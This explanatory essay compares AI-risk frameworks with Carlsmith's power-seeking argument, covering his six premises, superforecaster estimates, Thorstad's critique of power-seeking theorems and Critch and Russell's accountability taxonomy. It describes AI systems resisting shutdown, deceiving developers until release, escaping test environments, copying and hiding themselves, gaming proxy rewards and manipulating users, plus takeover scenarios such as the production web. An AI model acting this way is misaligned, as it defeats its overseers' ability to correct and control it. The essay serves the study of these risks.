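# AI risk frameworks since 2023 compared with the power-seeking argument

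## Background: arguments, frameworks and degrees of catastrophe

AI risk frameworks classify the ways artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm. Researchers, companies and governments have produced many of them since 2023. Earlier work on AI catastrophe mostly made one argument about a single advanced system with the wrong goals: people will build such a system, power over people will help it reach those goals, and people may be unable to take that power back. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out this argument unusually explicitly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides it into six premises and gives each a rough probability.

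Three later documents treat power-seeking AI as only one of several dangers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts runaway systems as one of four sources of catastrophe. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms by who is accountable for them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sets out the dangers the company wants to guard against and groups them by what would help. These broader lists raise the questions of how much of Carlsmith's argument they retain, and whether they include dangers he overlooked or only ones he had set aside.

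### Agents, misalignment and instrumental goals

Carlsmith counts a system as an agent if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A household robot sent to fetch coffee qualifies if it works out that the café on the corner has closed, compares two others and walks to the nearer one. A coffee machine on a timer does not qualify, and neither does a program that writes an excellent plan for getting coffee but does not carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish more loosely between tools, such as hammers and toasters, and systems that act on their own in pursuit of open-ended goals.

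Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. Suppose a robot is sent to fetch coffee. If it misreads a label and brings decaf, it has made a mistake while pursuing the right objective, so it is not misaligned in this sense. If it takes a cup from a stranger's table because its objective is to get coffee into its owner's hand as fast as possible, it is misaligned. Carlsmith's own comparison is between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. He has no rigorous test for telling the two kinds of failure apart and doubts that the line will always be sharp. Shah and colleagues instead draw the line by whether the system knows that it is causing harm its developer did not intend.

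An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. A robot can't fetch coffee or do laundry if it is switched off, so either task gives it a reason to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. Money, spare parts and access to more computers are also useful for most aims, which is why Carlsmith expects a capable planner with flawed objectives to seek power by default.

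Carlsmith draws some evidence for a link between bad objectives and power-seeking from a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated players in an arena with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects anyway, and the hiders learned to lock a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith cautions that the arena was simple, that nobody was trying to train the behavior out, and that it is unclear how much planning the players did. He treats the link as an empirical claim about a wide range of systems. He accepts that it could be false and lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

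The link can fail in a single case. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to town A but not town B in certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and possibly very harmful. But the system does not try to get more computers or stop engineers from overriding it, so in his view it does not threaten the whole future.

### Arguments and frameworks

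An argument is meant to show that something will or may happen. Carlsmith's premises run from the feasibility of building powerful agents to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and first estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. The conclusion depends on every premise, so a reader who rejects any one of them also rejects the argument.

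A framework is a scheme for sorting the ways something could happen, and its entries do not depend on one another as an argument's premises do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of their catastrophes are likelier than others and that some are mutually incompatible. Incompatible premises would make an argument unsound, but a framework can include incompatible entries because it lists what could go wrong, as a risk manager would. A reader can reject one entry and keep the others. However, an entry's inclusion is not evidence for it, so each entry still needs a reason to think it could happen and some idea of how likely it is. A framework can also contain an argument. Hendrycks and colleagues include a short chain of premises about power-seeking, close to Carlsmith's, in one of their four categories.

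A framework can also cover every risk and still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every event fits one of the two categories, but the categories don't help anyone understand the risks. They judge a taxonomy by whether it helps people find new risks or helpful interventions, which depends on the criterion used to sort the risks.

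Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause, so competition between companies or armies counts as a source of danger in its own right, even where nobody wants the harm. Critch and Russell sort by responsibility, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they meant it. Their scheme highlights cases with no responsible party, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and drove the US stock market down within minutes. Shah and colleagues sort by remedy. They separate harm by malicious users from harm by misaligned systems because defending against a bad person takes different work from defending against a bad AI system, and they warn that their risk areas overlap and leave gaps. They also list harms that arise from many actors at once, but set these aside because each tends to need its own solution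 and a single developer can do little about them.

Two hypothetical blackouts show how the grouping of risks depends on the framework. In Carlsmith's example, town B loses power because of a flawed objective. In Shah and colleagues' example, an AI agent overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Sorting risks by remedy separates the two. Carlsmith's blackout calls for closer oversight in training and for monitoring that treats the system as an untrusted insider, while the other calls for better testing and for checks on the system's actions before they take effect. Critch and Russell instead sort risks by whether one group built the system, whether that group expected a large effect on society, and whether it expected harm. If a single company built both controllers and expected only good to come of them, both blackouts would fall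 into the same category, provided they were large enough to count. That category does not distinguish a system with the wrong aim from one that blunders, which is the difference that matters most to Carlsmith.

### Yampolskiy's taxonomy and the events of 2023

Both 2023 papers cite Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which he described as essentially a classified list of ways an AI system could become a problem. It sorts them into eight categories by cause and timing. The four causes are deliberate action, human error, the system's environment and the system's changes to itself, and each can occur before or after deployment. If a hacker flips one sign in a deployed program's goal so that it maximises cancer cases instead of looking for a cure, that is deliberate action after deployment. If a cosmic ray flips a crucial bit in a deployed system's hardware, that is an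 environmental cause after deployment. Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the gravest cause, partly because a malicious designer can also build in all the other faults.

Power-seeking has no category of its own in this grid. Yampolskiy mentions it, or something close to it, in four of the eight categories: as a drive for dominance that designers build in by mistake, as self-preservation and resource-gathering that emerge after release, as a drive in a system that keeps improving itself, and as a pretence of good behaviour while a system waits to take over. It is spread across categories because he sorts by how a system went wrong, and different histories can lead to the same behaviour. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from the research literature, used the grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

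The audience for these arguments changed in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, co-author of *TASRA*, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total number of signatories at more than 350.

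The sentence does not explain how extinction would happen. Its organisers kept it short on purpose. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might "open up discussion". Discussion did follow. A week later the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng published an open letter, *Existential Risk?* (2023), in which he wrote that he respected many of the signatories but could not see how AI would cause extinction, and was looking for people who could explain it to him. He also repeated the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that such talk distracts from existing harms, including discrimination, surveillance and data theft. Bengio, on the other side of the dispute, conceded part of Ng's point in an interview for WNYC Studios, saying that researchers had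 not sufficiently discussed and studied the scenarios by which bad things could happen.

Critch and Russell make the connection explicit in their paper, dated 16 June, by opening with the extinction statement and then citing a joint call by Bengio and Ng for a better articulation of the concrete risks. Hendrycks and colleagues say they wrote their overview because accessible information about how an AI catastrophe might unfold was scarce and scattered across specialist papers. Given its length, the overview was presumably well under way before the statement came out, so it was probably not written as a reply to Ng, though it supplies much of what he was asking for.

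Hendrycks and colleagues cite Yampolskiy when they match their four categories to intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal causes, but they use "environmental" differently. They include economic and military competition under the term. Yampolskiy used "environment" for cosmic rays and, before deployment, the chance that somebody extracts a ready-made AI from an alien radio signal. Critch and Russell found Yampolskiy's classification useful but incomplete, because it presumes that a system's creators share one intention, and there may be no shared intention where many systems with different builders interact. This is a fair criticism of his categories. Yampolskiy did remark that a group of AI systems may be dangerous even if each member is safe, but the remark appears in a category about self-improving systems, where a reader looking for it would be unlikely to find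 it.

### How bad the outcome has to be

The documents also disagree about how bad things must get before they count.

| Document | Outcome | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | An event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Catastrophe, including existential catastrophe | Devastating consequences for vast numbers of people; existential if humanity could not recover |
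| Critch and Russell | Societal-scale harm | Harm to a whole society; harm to individuals and groups counts once it is widespread enough |
| Shah and colleagues | Severe harm | Significant harm to humanity; a self-driving car crash falls short, extinction qualifies, and society must judge the cases between |

A trillion dollars gives a rough measure of the distance. The flash crash wiped more than that off the US stock market before people stepped in and reversed it, and Critch and Russell use it as an example of societal harm. Carlsmith mentions a trillion dollars of damage as well, as his suggested mark for "high-impact" power-seeking in his fourth premise. Two more premises have to hold before he reaches the outcome his argument is about. (A fall in share prices that people can undo is a milder thing than the damage he has in mind, which only widens the gap.)

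Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar for catastrophe between these. In their bioterrorism story, a virus kills millions and is perhaps eventually contained, which is a catastrophe by their definition but not clearly an existential one. They argue for this bar on the grounds that disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated power already do harm, that AI could make each of them worse until society cannot recover, and that people who ignore the early stages get used to them.

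Shah and colleagues focus on severe harms because these call for unusual caution. With most risks, a developer can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it, but some harms are too large to learn from in that way. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to settle the question by theoretical analysis. The high bar for severity affects which risks Shah and colleagues include. They leave mistakes by AI systems out of their plans because ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They concede that such harm is unlikely partly because the bar for "severe" is so high. Critch and Russell set a lower bar, and two of their six types of risk cover technology whose effects turn out larger or worse than its creators expected.

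So a longer list of risks may be partly the result of a lower threshold for catastrophe. Carlsmith's reason for singling out power-seeking depends on his high threshold. He argues that a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and will not resist when people try to stop it, so it is hard to see how the harm would grow to an existential scale without being noticed and corrected. That reasoning is much weaker if the threshold is harm to a society. The grid that leaves town B short of electricity could then count as a catastrophe if enough towns were affected, and so could a flood of machine-written propaganda.

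The threshold cannot explain all of the difference. Carlsmith's claim is about catastrophe from AI behaviour that nobody intended, so it excludes people's deliberate use of AI, however much damage that does. He acknowledges other possible risks from AI, including existential ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a government that uses AI for surveillance and censorship until its rule becomes permanent. They class this as an existential catastrophe, and it would seem to meet Carlsmith's definition too, but the AI systems in it could be doing exactly what their owners want.

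## The six premises and what they leave out by design

Carlsmith argues that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
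4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 cover only power-seeking that the designers did not intend, so they leave out a government that uses obedient AI systems to make its rule permanent.

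### APS systems and PS-misalignment

APS stands for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and an APS system must have all three. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion, and a system doesn't have to excel at all of them. It plans agentically if it is an agent in his sense, like the robot that compares cafés before fetching coffee. It is strategically aware if its models of the world represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

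DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as a planner, but its model covers only the board. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. Several programs can also form an APS system together even if none would qualify alone. A company might automate its chief executive's planning with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the chosen plan into tasks.

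"PS" is short for power-seeking. A system is "fully PS-aligned" if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways because of a problem with its objectives. It is "practically PS-aligned" if no input it will actually receive would do so. A trading program that would copy itself to outside servers if it came across an unguarded password is not fully PS-aligned, but it is practically PS-aligned if it never comes across one. The premises use the practical version, so a PS-misaligned system is one that will receive at least one input after deployment that leads it to seek power in this way. Inputs include only information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, so tampering with a system's internals doesn't count.

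Developers can therefore make a system practically PS-aligned by changing its objectives, or by limiting its abilities and the situations it encounters. This makes the standard easier to reach than full alignment, but it is also much harder to forecast whether a system will meet it, because that depends on what happens after release.

### The case for each premise

The table gives the probability that Carlsmith put on each premise in 2021, assuming the earlier ones hold, and the running product.

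| Premise | What it adds | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | Systems capable enough to be dangerous can exist by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | People have reason to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | Unsafe but tempting systems are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | The flaw does great damage in the world | 65% | 13.5% |
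| 5. Disempowerment | People fail to contain it | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | The loss of power ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spends little time on feasibility. His 65% estimate draws on forecasts by colleagues at Open Philanthropy and on expert surveys, and he invites readers to use their own.

He uses "incentives" to mean more than demand. If the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, people could have incentives to build APS systems without caring about planning or strategic awareness, because the most efficient training methods happen to produce these abilities. But he gives most weight to how useful the abilities are. Running a company or a military campaign involves choosing actions by their likely consequences, and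 a system that can't do this can't take over much of the work. He assigns most of the remaining 20% to a future in which collections of specialised programs do the job instead. He notes that people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

Premise 3 is a comparison, so it can hold even if alignment is possible. Alignment is difficult partly because developers often reward a stand-in for what they want. For example, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to go round in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even when developers reward exactly what they want, a system can learn the wrong objective. If every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit, a system that always reaches the exit may have learned to look for green arrows, and in a new maze it would go to an arrow placed away from the exit.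 Testing might reveal the fault, but a system that could pursue its objective better after release has a reason to behave well until then.

Carlsmith still thinks this premise is more likely false than true. Many alignment failures will hold products back before they can do large-scale damage, because a developer who can't stop house-cleaning robots from harming cats will have trouble selling the robots. He also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He worries about an extremely useful system that passes its tests, either because it deceives its developers or because the tests don't resemble the situations it later encounters.

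In premise 4, he moves from a latent flaw to actual damage. He expects "warning shots" first, in which people catch weaker systems lying or trying to escape from test environments. The premise requires people to respond inadequately to these warnings, which he thinks is quite likely because many companies and governments will be able to build such systems and the least careful will put pressure on the rest. He compares this to climate change, which remains unsolved decades after scientists agreed on it.

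The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, which did not disempower anyone in the relevant sense. So the step from premise 4 to premise 5 is very large. A power-seeking system would need computers, money and either automated factories or human help, and it would face opponents with AI systems of their own. Serious failures would also lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. However, a fix might remove the visible misbehaviour without changing the objective, and careful developers might fall behind careless ones.

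Carlsmith gives the last premise 95%, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. He doubts one reason for rejecting it, that all sufficiently intelligent systems will arrive at good objectives. A program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it gets smarter.

### The estimates and their revisions

The premises' probabilities multiply to 5.1%, but the estimate isn't that precise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. His May 2022 revision gives only a new total, more than 10%, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to find more plausible. He published a shorter version of the argument as a book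 chapter in 2025. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses the premises as stated in that chapter, which are the same six with the same 2070 deadline.

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compared their answers with his original ones. They put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%, against his 5%. The gap comes largely from the last three:

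| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most in percentage points on premise 6, but this is partly a disagreement about values. How bad it would be for AI systems to take permanent control depends on what makes a future good, and a record of accurate predictions does little to settle that. Premise 5 affects the total more. Raising the superforecasters' figure for it to Carlsmith's 40% would multiply their result by eight, while using his figure for premise 6 would slightly more than double it. The main empirical disagreement is therefore over whether people could contain the problem after it had caused great damage.

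The superforecasters gave all six premises together a 1% chance of being true, but their answers on the last three multiply to 0.5%, so the total could be no higher than that even if the first three were certain. This may be because a group's median answers to separate questions need not multiply to its median answer for all of them together. The superforecasters also gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. That question allows 130 more years and doesn't require events to follow the six steps. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat in their direction, but not far.

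### What the argument excludes

The figures of 5% and 10% cover only part of the existential risk from AI. In a footnote near the end of the 2021 report, Carlsmith says that he leaves out scenarios in which AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways, and scenarios in which misalignment causes an existential catastrophe without power-seeking. The extra percentage point or two also covers only power-seeking. It allows for systems that escape before anyone decides to deploy them, systems that people build out of scientific curiosity rather than a strong incentive, and systems that seek power without meeting the full APS definition.

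The requirement that the power-seeking be unintended also excludes a future in which humanity deliberately shares power with AI systems. Carlsmith thinks this may turn out to be the right choice, and he is concerned with AI systems that force it on people. He also considers only systems that seek power as a means to other ends, not those that come to value it for its own sake.

The words "in aggregate" in premise 5 cover cases where thousands of misaligned systems, with different objectives and no common plan, together leave people without power. Carlsmith doesn't assume that one system comes to dominate the world, or that AI improves very suddenly. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single human rules the world.

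Carlsmith deliberately leaves out harm from the interaction of systems that each do what their designers intend, such as a flash crash caused by trading programs. Andrew Critch, later a co-author of *TASRA*, had argued that researchers should concentrate on situations with many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith mentions this view and disagrees. He judged it more pressing to get AI systems to reliably do what their own designers intend, and says he would feel substantially better about the future if people could do that.

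The 2070 deadline also narrows the claim. Carlsmith chose it so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The main arguments would work with a later date, which would give a higher probability.

### What the narrow scope buys

Because the argument makes one specific claim in six steps, critics can say exactly where they leave it. Thorstad lists several who leave at different points. Some doubt that anyone will build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Others reject the last premise, for instance because they don't think the world is made better by bringing happy people into existence, so that a future without humans need not be a loss. A single overall probability would hide these differences. (It can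 also hide how many separate things have to happen, though a long chain of premises can introduce biases of its own.)

The focus on power-seeking also lets Carlsmith explain how damage could grow. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. He considers an engineered virus a closer comparison because it does spread, but a virus can't notice what its opponents are doing and plan around them. A capable power-seeking system could copy itself, hide, and use the power it had gained to get more. Anyone who claims that another kind of AI failure could destroy humanity's prospects needs a different explanation of why people would not stop it in time.

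That explanation comes at a price, since it rests heavily on the hypothesis that misaligned planners will tend to seek power. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, tried to find out how much support this and other parts of the argument had. She broke the argument into claims that evidence could bear on:

| Heading | Claims about future AI systems | Nearest premise in Carlsmith |
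|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Some will, in the not-too-distant future, be highly capable, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training | 1 |
| Misalignment | Some will learn goals that their designers specified badly; others will learn goals that match the intended ones in training and diverge after deployment | 3 |
| Power-seeking | Some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals | 4 |
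| Existential consequences | This will permanently disempower humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe | 5 and 6 |

The table has no row for incentives. It also replaces Carlsmith's comparison between safe and unsafe systems with the simpler claim that some systems will develop misaligned goals. A good laboratory example could support the simpler claim. But Carlsmith's argument also requires that misaligned systems be easier to build than safe ones and that someone would want to deploy them, and the example would show neither.

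Hadshar found the strongest evidence for badly specified goals. In one case from 2019, a healthcare screening system used patients' predicted costs to measure how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. No such example had been catastrophic, and she found little evidence of goals that diverge after deployment. She reported no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system, but she was writing in 2023, and evidence from later models bears most directly on this finding. Her stronger expectation that some systems would seek power came from conceptual arguments and formal proofs. Six researchers she interviewed also tended to give conceptual arguments more weight than experiments, but all six worked on existential risk from AI and none was a sceptic.

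### Thorstad's objection to the proofs

The best-known proofs come from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Roughly, a state gives the agent more power if it could do well from there under many different reward functions. As Thorstad presents it, the definition is:

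Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

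Turner and colleagues then reassign the same rewards to different states in every possible way and count the results. Suppose an agent that cares only about where it ends up must choose between switching off and entering a room with three places to settle. Four different rewards can go to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Switching off gets the highest reward in six, and one of the places in the room gets it in the other 18. Most ways of assigning the rewards therefore favour staying on. The general theorem is that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, at least as many reassignments give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A second theorem gives a similar result for which action is best. Turner and colleagues conjecture from this that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

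An earlier working paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raised five challenges to proofs like these. The 2026 paper concentrates on three. The first is that the theorems don't establish what the argument requires, because they give some reason to expect an agent to avoid being switched off but don't show whether it would disempower humanity. "Power" in the formula means the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could seek in order to save whales.

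Next, Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there, which would give engineers an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. A defender of the theorem could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

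Thorstad's last challenge seems the most damaging. An agent acts on the values it has, and the number of ways to rearrange those values doesn't show how likely it was to end up with different ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Turning the count into a probability requires knowing how training selects an agent's values, and the model doesn't include training. Turner's later theorems cover more realistic agents, which accept any good enough plan instead of insisting on the best, but they still don't explain how agents get their values.

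The best defence of Carlsmith is that he doesn't rely on the count. He cites Turner's work as a formal version of a similar argument, but his own hypothesis is about a system that is already planning in pursuit of a bad objective and can recognise that power would help. Thorstad's law-abiding pedestrian isn't a counterexample to that hypothesis, because the pedestrian has good values.

Thorstad has a broader objection that does apply to this version. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that for the argument to work, a wide range of agents would have to want power so strongly that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Mild misalignment isn't enough, since nobody should expect a system that cares slightly too much about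 people drinking green tea to take over the world.

Carlsmith had considered the comparison with people, writing that most humans don't try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Their restraint depends partly on how hard power is to get and on the laws and rivals that hold them in check, and a much more capable system might face weaker obstacles. His premises also require less than Thorstad suggests. Some deployed systems must seek power and the effects must add up, but no single system has to aim at ruling everyone.

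The remaining question is how badly misaligned future systems will be. As evidence that they may have decent values, Thorstad reports a conversation in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. But Carlsmith's report already expects advanced systems to understand what people want, because that understanding makes them more capable. He thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A good answer in a conversation, such as GPT-4o's refusal, is much better evidence that a system understands what people want than that it is motivated to pursue it.

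Carlsmith accepts that training might produce systems that never consider plans for seizing power, even when their objectives are flawed. He calls this a "delicate dance", because such a system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it could recognise, but he says it would be great news if it proved easy. Premise 3 is already about power-seeking systems, so this possibility counts against the 40% he gives that premise. Thorstad's doubts about how much power a system would want count mainly against premise 5, where the superforecasters were already far more sceptical than Carlsmith.

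## Classifying societal-scale harm by who is accountable

Carlsmith's argument depends on the objectives of AI systems. TASRA, Critch and Russell's June 2023 taxonomy, classifies harms by the conduct of the people behind the technology. Critch and Russell agree that a single misaligned system is dangerous, but they say that most research on societal-scale risk has addressed only that danger. This partly corrects Russell's own earlier work. In 2019 he used one person dealing with one machine as a model for humanity's relationship with its machines, and he and Critch now say that this view is not enough.

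### Five questions and six types

The tree starts with a harm that an AI technology has caused to a whole society. Five yes/no questions follow. A "no" assigns the harm to a type, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
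| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Are they primarily state actors? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

Short fictional stories illustrate most of the types. For "bigger than expected", a social media company generates a large amount of artificial hate speech to test its filters. The material leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred start using its arguments. For "worse than expected", an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and over several years it leaves much of the population anxious and distrustful. For "wilful indifference", a company's automated testing system finds that it can win users by getting them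 to cause each other problems that only the company's products can solve. Some employees object, but the strategy is profitable, and an outside audit fails because nobody can work out what the system is doing. Critch and Russell tell no story about criminals, since they think such cases are easy to imagine. Under state weaponisation they discuss military drones, which might fight each other at first but eventually kill people in huge numbers.

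TASRA borrows its structure from fault tree analysis, a method that safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. The root of a fault tree is the failure that engineers want to prevent, and each branch tests a condition, such as whether a subsystem is working or how hot the surroundings are. If the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, the end points cover all the ways of reaching the failure. TASRA's tree branches only on yes-or-no questions. Each question has a single answer for any given harm, so every societal-scale harm from AI falls into exactly one of the six types.

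When Critch announced his paper with Russell, he hoped it would make a good case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. But an exhaustive classification is easy to construct, as the paper's example of prime-numbered days shows. The tree also contains no probabilities, so a reader learns that every harm fits somewhere in it but not which harms to expect.

The guarantee also depends on each question having an answer. A company counts as a unified group in the tree, but its engineers may expect a product to do harm while its executives do not. The story of the failed audit includes this disagreement, and the tree has no rule for deciding whose expectation counts. If there is no group whose expectations anyone could ask about, the case is classified as "diffusion of responsibility", which Critch and Russell describe as a hedge against gaps in the other five types.

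### The flash crash as a precedent

Their real example of diffuse responsibility is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the official report, quoted by the economists Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and their colleagues in the LSE Business Review, it began when a mutual fund company set out to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier. Some securities traded at prices 60% or more away from their levels shortly before, but most had recovered within about half an hour.

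Many other programs contributed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices swing more violently. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, said "there was no one culprit". He described a market with few buyers and existing worries about Europe, in which traders carried the shock from one exchange to others within minutes.

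Six years after the crash, the CFTC (2016) announced a proposed settlement in which Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, admitted that he had successfully manipulated the same futures market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. This does not make him the sole cause, but it shows that the crash's classification depends on what one counts as "the technology". If it is the whole population of trading programs, no unified group created it, and the crash belongs under diffusion of responsibility. If it is the fund's selling program, a single accountable company was behind it and presumably did not expect to shake the stock market, so the crash belongs under harm that was bigger than expected. If it is the software Sarao used to deceive other traders, the crash looks more like criminal weaponisation. Critch and Russell choose the first description, which fits the official account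 best, but nothing in the tree itself favours that choice.

The crash shows that automated systems from many companies can together do great damage that none of the companies wanted. Bloomberg Law's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Spoofing* (2016) put the temporary loss at almost $1 trillion, slightly below Critch and Russell's figure. People reversed the damage the same afternoon, so the crash does not show that such damage could last. The paper relies on fiction to describe a catastrophe that people cannot reverse.

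### The production web

The story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to build software that advises managers, and managers find they can let it run their staff directly. One company makes a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their rivals' prices, and nearly all of them automate or close. Life gets better for most people at first, because goods are cheap and many of those who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire on.

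Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with each other. Together they can make everything they need, and this self-sufficient group is the "production web" of the title. Their objectives are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that the software learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. In the best case, people organise a shutdown and live through decades of hardship and possibly famine. In the worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

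Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spread while it was helping its users.
2. People gradually handed control to AI systems, because companies could compete better by automating their own work and by dealing with other automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow down.
4. Once the automated companies could supply each other, nothing in their production or trade gave them a reason to protect human well-being, and they eventually became harmful.

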